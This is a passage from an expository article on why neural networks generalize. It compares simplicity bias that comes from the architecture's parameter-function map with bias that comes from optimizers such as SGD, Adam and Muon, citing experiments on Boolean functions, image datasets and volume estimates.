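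Valle Pérez and his co-authors acknowledge that a map can meet the conditions without being biased. The argument gives the form a bias should take if there is one. Consider a model with 128 real-valued parameters, one for each seven-digit input, that outputs 1 on an input if its parameter is positive. The map is simple and nonlinear, and infinitely many settings compute each function. But if every parameter is equally likely to be positive or negative, every function has probability $2^{-128}$, so there is no simplicity bias even though the bound holds.

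The upper bound is tiny for complex functions, so they must be improbable, but simple functions can be rare too. The bound for a simple function is large, and $P(f)$ can lie anywhere below it, including at zero, as with XOR in the single unit. Dingle and his co-authors also have statistical lower bounds, which show that a randomly drawn function usually has a probability close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. This result describes typical draws, so a particular rule can have a very short program and still almost never appear.

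### Random draws on seven digits

The evidence that networks have a bias comes from sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew parameters for the network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, the chance of drawing any function twice in 100 million attempts would be less than one in $10^{22}$. But many functions appeared repeatedly.

They ranked the functions by frequency and found that the probability of the function at rank $r$ closely followed

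$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r} .$$

This formula has no adjustable constants and is a form of Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies in text. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1 percent of all draws, and probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample had ten billion draws, enough to test the formula over only about ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation.

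All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, or by how often flipping one or two input digits changes the output. Drawing the parameters from bell curves or from uniform distributions of various widths made little difference.

They then trained the network on functions of different complexity, and it made more errors on unseen inputs when the target was more complex. The error also rose with complexity in a separate test where every target had equally many zeros and ones, so the pattern wasn't only due to simple targets often giving the same output on nearly every input.

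However, the choice of targets favours the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues picked them by drawing random parameters for the same network, so even the complex targets were functions it was unusually likely to compute. On truly random functions, the network did no better than guessing.

### A bias strong enough to cancel the growth in functions

These experiments couldn't show that the simplicity bias made the network generalize, because the researchers had no good way to change the bias. With the usual hidden units, called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative numbers with zero, the bias barely depends on the size of the random weights. If the constants are all zero, scaling up all the weights by the same factor multiplies the output by a positive number, which doesn't change the predicted class. If they aren't all zero, this doesn't hold exactly.

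In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues solved this by using tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, a tanh unit's output changes smoothly with its input. When the weights are large, the output is almost always near −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can flip it from one to the other. Over many layers, these flips amplify slight differences between inputs until the network's outputs are nearly unrelated. This is called the chaotic regime, and earlier work had shown that simplicity bias is weaker there.

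Their networks had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer. They drew the weights from a bell curve whose standard deviation, the weight scale, ranged from 1 to 8, and took $10^8$ samples to estimate $P(f)$. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every label, then tested them on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times for each target, from different random starting points. The optimizer was a version of stochastic gradient descent that returns more often to examples it has recently got wrong.

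Networks initialized with a weight scale of 1 generalized much better on simple targets than those initialized with a scale of 8, but both did poorly on very complex targets. For three of the targets, the researchers also looked at the complexity of the function each run learned. At scale 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, while networks at scale 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target.

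Yet the networks at scale 8 still have an enormous simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This isn't enough, because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. The probability that a random network computes some function of complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) = \sum_{f:\,\tilde K(f) = K} P(f) \;\approx\; 2^{K} \cdot 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K},$$

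apart from a constant factor. With $a = 1$, the bias cancels the growth and every level of complexity is about equally likely.

With $a = \tfrac12$, any one function of 20 bits is $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely as any one function of 100 bits. But there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions of 100 bits, so a random network is about a trillion times as likely to compute some 100-bit function as some 20-bit one.

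Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat $P(K)$ at scale 1, but at scale 8 almost all of the probability was on complex functions. The formula for ranks also gives a flat distribution. The functions from rank $2^k$ to rank $2^{k+1}$ have a combined probability of about $1/128$ for every $k$, even though the number of functions in this range doubles each time $k$ increases by 1.

### What a flat distribution does for learning

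Even if any given simple function is more likely than any given complex one, a random network won't necessarily be likely to compute a simple function, though informal accounts of these results often treat the two claims as one. There can be so many complex functions that together they are more likely than the simple ones, as they are at scale 8. The coding-theorem bound also doesn't establish that any given simple function is more likely than any given complex one, because it allows some simple functions to have low probability.

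The measured distribution survives this objection, but it is a more modest result than the second claim. If $P(K)$ is flat, a random network is as likely to compute a function with a 100-bit description as one with a 20-bit description. This is remarkable only because so few functions are simple. Fewer than one function in $2^{64}$ has a description shorter than 64 bits, but with a flat distribution, about half of all random networks would compute such a function.

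A flat distribution is enough to learn from, because training labels rule out complex and simple functions at the same rate, and there are few simple ones. Suppose there are $2^K$ functions at each complexity $K$ up to 128 bits, each with a prior proportional to $2^{-aK}$. The target function has a complexity of 30 bits, and there are 64 training labels. A function unrelated to the target matches each label half the time, so about $2^{K-64}$ functions of complexity $K$ fit all the labels by chance.

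With $a = 1$, the lucky functions at each level have a combined weight of $2^{-64}$, or about $2^{-57}$ across all levels. The target has a weight of $2^{-30}$, so it is about 130 million times as likely as all of them together. With $a = \tfrac12$, the lucky functions of 128 bits alone have a combined weight of 1 and the target has a weight of $2^{-15}$, so the odds against the target are more than 30,000 to one.

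In this idealized case, the bias doesn't have to cancel the growth exactly, although Mingard and colleagues describe the cancellation as exact. A 30-bit target is favoured once $a$ is above about 0.68, and a 50-bit target once it is above about 0.87. With a somewhat weaker bias, a learner would therefore fail on more complex targets first.

Mingard and colleagues did a related calculation with measured quantities. By Bayes' rule, a training set $S$ eliminates every function that disagrees with a label and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs survives $m$ random labels with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 64$, that is about one in 850. Grouping functions by complexity gives

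$$P(K \mid S) \;\propto\; P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle ,$$

where the brackets stand for an average over the five functions of complexity $K$ that come closest to the target. The first factor depends on the architecture and the weight scale but not on the data. The second depends on the target but not on the network.

The prediction matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for three targets and several training set sizes, at both weight scales. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The calculation has no term for gradient descent, so its success suggests that the trained networks' bias comes mostly from the parameter-function map, at least for networks this small. In the experiment, a larger weight scale changes the starting point of training as well as the prior, and the calculation addresses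 this weakness.

### Components that raise or lower complexity

The tanh networks show that changing the size of an architecture's weights can remove much of its simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network control this bias. They built networks with two real-valued inputs, drew the parameters at random and evaluated each network on a grid of points. The outputs form a greyscale image, which is smooth for a simple function and looks like static for a very complex one.

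They measured complexity by the average frequency of the sine waves that make up the image, by the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely. The table shows how each design choice affected complexity.

| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
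| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine and bell-shaped units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Pushes complexity close to the lowest levels for all types of unit |
| Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a fixed mean and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
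| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Raises complexity, even with ReLU units |
| More units per layer | None |

Almost every ReLU network with random parameters had low complexity. Such networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted parameters that random draws are very unlikely to produce. Residual connections reduce complexity by letting signals bypass nonlinear steps that would otherwise add complexity at each layer.

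For comparison, Teney and colleagues built an architecture whose parameters are the strengths and offsets of sine waves, with equal weight on every frequency. With random parameters, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is useless in practice because it has no bias that would help it generalize from the training examples to new inputs.

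Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a characteristic level of complexity, which need not be low, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected a bias toward simple functions in many kinds of network. These positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Teney and colleagues study the complexity of a typical draw, which corresponds to $P(K)$, while the coding-theorem bound applies to the probability of a single function. In a tanh network with large weights, typical draws are complex even though the simplest functions remain the most likely individually.

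Simplicity in these experiments also means smoothness more than short program length. A random ReLU network will hardly ever produce a rule like parity on a fine grid, which a short program can compute but which flips between neighboring points.

### Tasks that call for more complexity

Teney and colleagues used a task based on remainders to test whether the bias of random networks carries over to trained ones. Each input is a list of several whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depends on whether the remainder when their sum is divided by $M$ is at most $M/2$. The labels repeat each time the sum increases by $M$, so a smaller $M$ gives a higher frequency.

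ReLU networks learned the rule for $M = 10$, but for $M = 7$ and $M = 4$ they failed on new inputs even though they could fit the training set perfectly. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units learned all three versions, provided the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. This multiplication raises a network's characteristic complexity without changing its weights, which avoids the side effects of larger starting weights on training. With bell-shaped units, the best constant was larger for tasks with higher frequencies.

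However, some types of unit failed regardless of the constant. Matching the architecture's overall complexity to the task's helps, but two architectures with the same average frequency can still be biased towards different patterns.

The same constant also affected which of two cues a network used. Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from an image that combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour, either of which was enough to predict the number accurately in training. Networks with a low characteristic complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate complexity and fell at higher levels. A bias toward the simplest available function would explain only the reliance on colour.

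Teney and colleagues tested whether a complex starting function leads to a complex trained one. They started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased toward simple ones, and training didn't end in a complex solution. They infer that the architecture determines the complexity of both the random network and the trained one, so the random network's complexity reflects the architecture's bias but doesn't cause the trained network's complexity.

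*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), a follow-up, uses a learning procedure to choose the shape of the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. On image tasks, the learned shapes were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. Other shapes, with a prior toward more complex functions, did better on several tabular-data tasks, predicting numerical values, data with misleading shortcuts, and arithmetic tasks of the kind on which networks grok.

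This supports the idea that standard architectures suit images because people developed them on image problems. It also means that a simplicity bias that works on photographs may not work on other data. Customer records or a rule for modular addition, for example, may have a structure that a smooth function approximates badly.

### From seven digits to large networks

Nobody can estimate $P(f)$ by counting for a large set of photographs, because even with only two classes there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 images, and a sample would almost never contain the same labelling twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation instead. As the layers of a random network become wider, the distribution of its outputs on any fixed set of images approaches a multi-dimensional bell curve, called a Gaussian process, whose shape can be calculated from the architecture. For sets of ten images,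 the approximation agreed closely with direct counts from ten million random networks.

They applied this to a convolutional network with four layers and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They obtained 250 labellings from 250 random parameter settings and calculated how likely each one was. The more likely labellings were simpler, meaning that fewer images were close to a point that the network classifies differently. So the link between probability and simplicity extends to photographs and convolutional networks, although this experiment covers only labellings that random networks produce.

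Real labels are a harder test. The quantity that matters is $P(U)$, the probability that a random network fits every label in the training set. If a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probability, its expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The more likely random parameters are to fit the labels, the lower the guaranteed error.

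Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated this bound for training sets of 10,000 images divided into two classes. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. All numbers are percentages, and guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
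| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the bound corresponds to a $P(U)$ of roughly $2^{-2000}$, compared with $2^{-10{,}000}$ if all labellings were equally likely. The architecture therefore makes the true labels far more likely than arbitrary ones. Replacing some of the labels with random ones lowered $P(U)$ by many orders of magnitude and raised both the bound and the actual error.

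On CIFAR-10 the bound is barely below 50 percent for the convolutional network and above 50 percent for the fully connected one, so it guarantees almost nothing, even though both networks do considerably better than guessing. The bound also depends on the variance assumed for the random weights. The prior over functions can account for much of the generalization on handwritten digits and clothing, but this calculation leaves most of the performance on photographs unexplained.

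Mingard and colleagues instead varied the weight scale of fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer, which they trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The error on new images rose with the weight scale and the number of layers, as expected if both weaken the simplicity bias. On MNIST, they also sampled 20,000 random networks and found that increasing the weight scale from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more likely. When they randomized a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with the stronger bias had a smaller advantage.

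These results resemble those on seven digits, but the systems were too large for the researchers to calculate how the data should change the distribution of functions, so the prediction that worked for the small networks remains untested on images. The researchers also managed only to weaken the bias. If they could strengthen it substantially, they could test whether the learner starts to miss complex targets, as it should when the bias is too strong.

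The evidence for language models comes from untrained networks. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, random weights and a single random token, then had it generate 100 more tokens by always choosing the most likely next one. The output was fairly compressible on average over 1,000 such sequences. As in the small networks, replacing the GELU units with ReLU made the output more compressible, and replacing them with tanh or sine units made it less compressible. Some of the regularity comes from the generation method, because always choosing the most likely token encourages repetition. Sampling randomly from the model's probabilities would presumably give much less regular text.

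Size alone doesn't seem to strengthen the simplicity bias of random networks. Teney and colleagues found no effect of width, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the number of parameters should matter little once a network can express nearly every function. If simplicity bias grows with scale, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes, the increase probably comes from training. Mingard and colleagues offer their theory to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they likewise expect much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from biases that the optimizer adds.

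## Whether the architecture or the optimizer supplies the bias

If the architecture supplies the simplicity bias, any method that finds low-loss parameters without favouring some of them over others should generalize about equally well. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe this view in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where the architecture makes simple functions abundant in parameter space and the optimizer only has to lower the loss. If the optimizer supplies the bias, gradient descent should find simpler functions than a random draw from the parameters that fit the same data would.

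### The maximum-margin solution

The optimizer's effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by weights $w$ and predicts the class from the sign of $w \cdot x_i$. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the usual loss is

$$\sum_i \ln\big(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\big).$$

Suppose some $w$ classifies every training example correctly. Scaling that $w$ up always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Gradient descent makes $w$ longer for as long as it runs, but this does not determine the direction of $w$.

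Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of $w$ converges to the one with the maximum margin, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. We can write $w = Ru$, where $u$ has length one. When $R$ is large, the update multiplies the contribution of example $i$ by about $e^{-R m_i}$, where $m_i = y_i\,u \cdot x_i$ is its distance from the boundary. At $R = 10$, this factor is about 22,000 times as large for an example at distance 1 as for one at distance 2. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the nearest examples, and they turn the boundary away from those examples until no further turn would increase the smallest distance.

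For example, suppose the training set contains the points $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2, -1)$ with label $-1$. Half of all directions for $w$ classify both points correctly, and a random draw could return any of them. Gradient descent converges to the direction $(2, 1)$.

The maximum-margin direction is also the direction of the smallest $w$ that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent therefore converges to the same direction as training with a vanishingly weak L2 penalty, even though its loss contains no penalty. It converges slowly because $R$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

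### Low rank without weight decay

Gradient descent can also favour low rank. In the 2-by-2 table used earlier to explain weight decay, the data fix three entries at 1 and leave the fourth, $x$, open. If the four entries are themselves the weights, the loss doesn't depend on $x$, so gradient descent leaves $x$ at its starting value. If the model instead computes the table as a product of two matrices and starts from tiny weights, gradient descent brings $x$ close to 1, the value that gives the table rank 1. Weight decay favours the same answer, but this training doesn't use it.

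The reason is that strong components of the target grow first. Take a single component with target strength $s$, which the model computes as the product of two equal weights, $a \cdot a$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(s - a^2)^2$, and steps so small that training is nearly continuous, each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(s - a^2).$$

While $a$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $s$. Suppose two components have target strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at $a^2 = 0.000001$. By time 1.9, the stronger one has reached half its target, while the weaker one is still below 0.0001 and doesn't reach half its target until time 6.9. Between those times, the model's rank is almost exactly one, and it stays near one if one component is enough to fit the data.

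*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the general result that two-layer networks without activation functions, when started from small weights, learn the components one at a time, from strong to weak. The rank therefore rises gradually during training.

This bias comes from the optimizer and the architecture together. Gradient descent on four separate entries doesn't produce it. Neither does gradient descent on a product of matrices that starts from large weights, because the weak components are then present from the beginning.

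### Training as a random draw

The strongest evidence for the architecture comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the same network from many random starting points, typically between 10,000 and a million. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, then recorded how the network labelled a set of test inputs. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every test input. The share of runs that ended in a function $f$ estimates $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches $f$ when trained on the set $S$.

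They compared this with the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute $f$, given that they fit $S$. For any function that fits, this Bayesian posterior probability is

$$P_{\text{B}}(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is again the prior and $P(S)$ is the combined prior of all functions that fit. No optimizer enters the formula. Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior with the Gaussian-process approximation for wide networks.

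The two probabilities were similar for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on data that included images and film reviews. They were also similar when the networks were trained with Adam or three other variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found functions from the small group with high posterior probability, which also had low test error and low complexity. Mingard and colleagues concluded that these networks generalize mainly because of the parameter-function map, and that the optimizer has a second-order effect.

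Those differences could still matter. A tenfold difference in the probability of the best function looks small on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it could change the average test accuracy considerably. The approximation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it may account for part of any mismatch or agreement.

### Guessing instead of descending

One can also fit a network without gradient descent by "guess and check", which draws all the parameters at random, tests whether the network fits the training set, and repeats until one does. The result is a random draw from the parameter settings that fit. According to the volume hypothesis, networks that generalize well take up most of the volume of these settings, so guess and check should generalize about as well as gradient descent.

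In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that guessing (drawing random weights until a network fits the training data) generalized about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024, attributing the result to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and normalized the loss. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, guessing generalized worse than gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had also found that guessing improved in wider networks, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width helped only gradient descent, as Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*

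Guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets, because it takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average to find a network that fits. That would be roughly $2^{2000}$ draws for the convolutional network and 10,000 handwritten digits discussed earlier. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples from two classes.

Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit with methods from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving particles. They estimated how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the volume at low training loss peaked at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD, which supports the volume hypothesis. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

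### Measuring the typical network that fits

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little data and Yang and colleagues much more, so they compared the typical network that fits the training data with a trained one at 30, 300 and 600 examples.

Each weight in their networks is either $+1$ or $-1$. The base network has 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of networks that get $A$ training examples and $Q$ test images right. The researchers wanted to know which $Q$ is most common among networks that get every training example right.

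They estimated $g$ with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that takes a random walk through the possible networks. Each step flips a few weights, usually three to nine, and computes the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$. The walk accepts the change with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')}\right).$$

If one combination of accuracies has a thousand times as many networks as another, random flips lead into it a thousand times as often as out of it, but the walk accepts only one in a thousand of the moves into it. With the correct values of $g$, the walk would therefore spend equal time at every combination.

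Because $g$ is unknown, the algorithm starts with the same value for every combination. After each step, it multiplies the current combination's value by a factor, initially $e \approx 2.72$, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root and restarts the visit counts. After 17 such reductions, the factor is so close to 1 that further steps barely change the estimate.

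Several walks ran in parallel and occasionally exchanged networks. Each covered a narrow range of test accuracies that overlapped with the ranges next to it. Every step required a test on all 10,000 images, so the longest run took 645 hours.

The estimated $g$ drops so steeply on either side of its peak that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table shows how many percentage points gradient descent exceeded this typical accuracy by, first with a small batch of examples at each step and then with the whole training set. The deeper network has one more convolutional layer than the base network, and the wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

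| Data and network | Small batches: 30 examples | 300 | 600 | Whole set: 30 examples | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
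| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

For the base network on MNIST, the typical accuracy rose from 28.5 percent with 30 examples to 75.0 percent with 600, while the accuracy from small-batch training rose from 55.9 to 81.7 percent. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This conclusion would reconcile the earlier studies.

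The lead shrank in every row between 30 and 600 examples, but it grew between 300 and 600 in four of the twelve comparisons and never fell below 10 points for the wider networks. Part of the decline comes from measuring in percentage points, because a lead has less room as both accuracies approach 100 percent. Measured by the ratio of errors instead, the optimizer's advantage shrank only on Fashion-MNIST, where the ratio fell for all three networks. On MNIST, the ratio rose for all three. The typical base network there made 1.7 times as many errors with 30 examples as one trained on the whole set at every step, and 2.2 times as many with 600.

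Using the whole training set at every step gave higher average accuracy than using small batches in 16 of the 18 cases. The randomness of SGD therefore can't explain the lead over typical networks, at least in these experiments.

The "SGD" in this study is also unusual. Binary weights can't change by small amounts, so the researchers combined Adam with BinaryConnect, which trains real-valued weights and rounds each one to $+1$ or $-1$ when it computes the output. Typical language models have real-valued weights and far more of them. Even the largest training set was a hundredth the size of MNIST, so the experiment can't show whether the lead disappears with more data.

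Pakman and colleagues also object to treating the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation, because whether a function generalizes depends on the target. In their view, good solutions occupy a large volume because the architecture is biased toward simple functions, whatever the target, and the targets are simple too.

### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved when guessing works in one simplified model. The model has to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, and it represents the matrix as a product of other matrices. The table with one missing entry is a small example with three measurements. The depth is the number of matrices in the product, and the width is their inner dimension.

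As the model gets wider, guess and check's predictions of unmeasured entries become no better than those of random weights that ignore the data. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum with as many terms as the width, so in a very wide model the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing that three of four entries are 1 therefore gives no information about the fourth. Guess and check fills it in with a random number centred on zero, while gradient descent from tiny weights fills in something close to 1.

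For two-layer models without activation functions, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the target if it starts from small enough weights and the measurements are spread evenly enough over the matrix. Together, the two theorems prove that guessing does worse than gradient descent in one case. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first such proof.

Depth has the opposite effect. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying matrices together compounds these differences. If each of ten matrices stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, their product would stretch it about 58 times as much. The product of many layers is therefore usually close to rank one. If the target also has rank one, almost every guess that fits the measurements is close to the target, and the probability of failure falls at least as fast as one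 over the depth. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and improved with depth, up to the ten layers tested. Gradient descent did well throughout, though somewhat worse with leaky ReLU, an activation the theorems don't cover.

The result on width doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. It requires activations such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, which rules out ReLU. Each column of the matrix also corresponds to a network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs have nothing in common, whereas two photographs of a cat do, so a wide random network will tend to give the photographs related outputs. In the experiments with binary weights, doubling the width slightly raised the typical accuracy in five of six cases.

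### A small network inside a large one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for guessing in ReLU networks of any depth. They consider a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose parameters lie between $-M$ and $M$, and draw one setting uniformly at random from those that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can produce the correct outputs, the probability that the random network is wrong by more than the tolerance on a new input is, with high probability, at most about

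$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output.

The proof works by counting the ways to place the small network inside the large one. Suppose each layer of the large network has 1,000 units and the small network needs ten of them. The weights among those ten units must be nearly right. The other 990 units must output zero, which happens if their constants are strongly negative and the weights they receive from the ten are small. Only 11,000 of the 1,001,000 parameters in a hidden layer therefore have to lie in a narrow range. The other 990,000 are weights leaving the units that output zero, so they can take any value.

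Suppose the narrow range is a thousandth of the full one. Ignoring the first layer and the output, the copies of the small network then fill at least $1000^{-11{,}000 D}$ of parameter space. A network that is wrong on a share $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with a probability of at most $e^{-tn}$, so on average, bad networks that fit take up at most that share. Good networks dominate once

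$$t\,n > 11{,}000\,D \ln 1000 .$$

With ten layers, the right-hand side is about 760,000. If all the parameters had to be right, it would be about 69 million. The large network therefore needs far fewer examples than one would expect from its size, because most of its parameters have no effect in these solutions.

The guarantee depends on the smallest network that explains the data, the measure of simplicity here, but it weakens as the large network grows. With $n$ fixed and $W$ increasing, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that guessing fails in very wide models.

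Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. Madhow and Wang prove that a random network can generalize even when it must fit some wrong labels, because the large network can contain the small one plus a few extra units that store them. But if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is on the order of $W\varepsilon$, which is well above 1 for a width of 1,000 and 1 percent wrong labels.

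### The volume around trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around one trained network, because neither guessing nor the Wang–Landau algorithm is practical for a language model. They move from the network's parameters in many random directions and measure how far they can go in each before the outputs change by more than a set amount. They then weight the region around the network by the distribution used to initialize training, which gives the probability that random parameters would land in it.

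In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all the volume lies along a few unusually flat directions, which random sampling almost always misses. Scherlis and Belrose used Adam's record of past gradients to sample flat directions more often. This greatly raised their volume estimates, but most are probably still too low.

For the Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. As a code length, this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. Storing the parameters directly would take only 32 bits each, so the estimate isn't a useful absolute measure of the model's complexity.

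Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with an added term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The network fitted the training data but generalized worse than a normally trained one, and its estimated volume was smaller, as one would expect if the architecture gives bad solutions little room. This doesn't show that gradient descent finds solutions with probability proportional to their volume, and there could be many small regions like the one around this bad network.

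Networks that generalize unusually well can also have small volumes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained some fully connected networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images and others on only 60 of them. Test accuracy was 97.7 percent for the networks trained on the full set and 67.5 percent for those trained on 60 images. Both groups fitted the 60 images, so their volumes could be compared by measuring how far the parameters could move before the loss on those images exceeded a threshold. The less accurate networks had the larger volume. Training on 60 images therefore doesn't lead to the best function that fits them, and the smaller volume of the better solutions may explain why.

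So a larger volume doesn't always mean better generalization. The volume hypothesis would be wrong for 60 images if "generalize well" meant 97.7 percent accuracy. The results better support the weaker claim that volume determines the accuracy to expect from a given amount of data. More data shrinks all the regions, but shrinks those of less accurate networks faster. Fan and colleagues found this pattern on several sets of images.

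Modular arithmetic and a task with two intertwined spirals were exceptions, because once networks had enough training data, adding more sometimes increased the volume around them. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together take up more volume than a few large ones, but they did not count the regions. During grokking, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. The rule for modular addition has a short description, so volume around a trained network and description length can rank solutions differently.

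### SGD, Adam and Muon

If the architecture supplied all of the bias, changing the optimizer would affect only the speed of training. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with Muon, a fast optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. The gradient of each weight matrix is a sum of components with different strengths, $G = USV^\top$. Muon updates the weights with approximately $UV^\top$, so strong and weak components change at the same speed.

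In the earlier example with target strengths of 4 and 1, a simplified version of Muon makes every weight grow at the same constant speed. With suitable units, both components then have strength $t^2$ at time $t$, so the weaker one reaches its target at time 1 and the stronger one at time 2. The model has rank two throughout and never passes through the simpler rank-one solution.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for consequences in three small experiments. In one, a network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, but it trained on only 14 of the 49 format pairs. With SGD, it also translated the other pairs correctly, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task needs. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others, and the shared layer's rank was much higher.

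In another experiment, a small transformer was trained to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it did almost as well on steps of −2, which it had never seen, as on steps of 2. The version trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. Since the architecture and the training task were the same, the difference must come from the optimizer.

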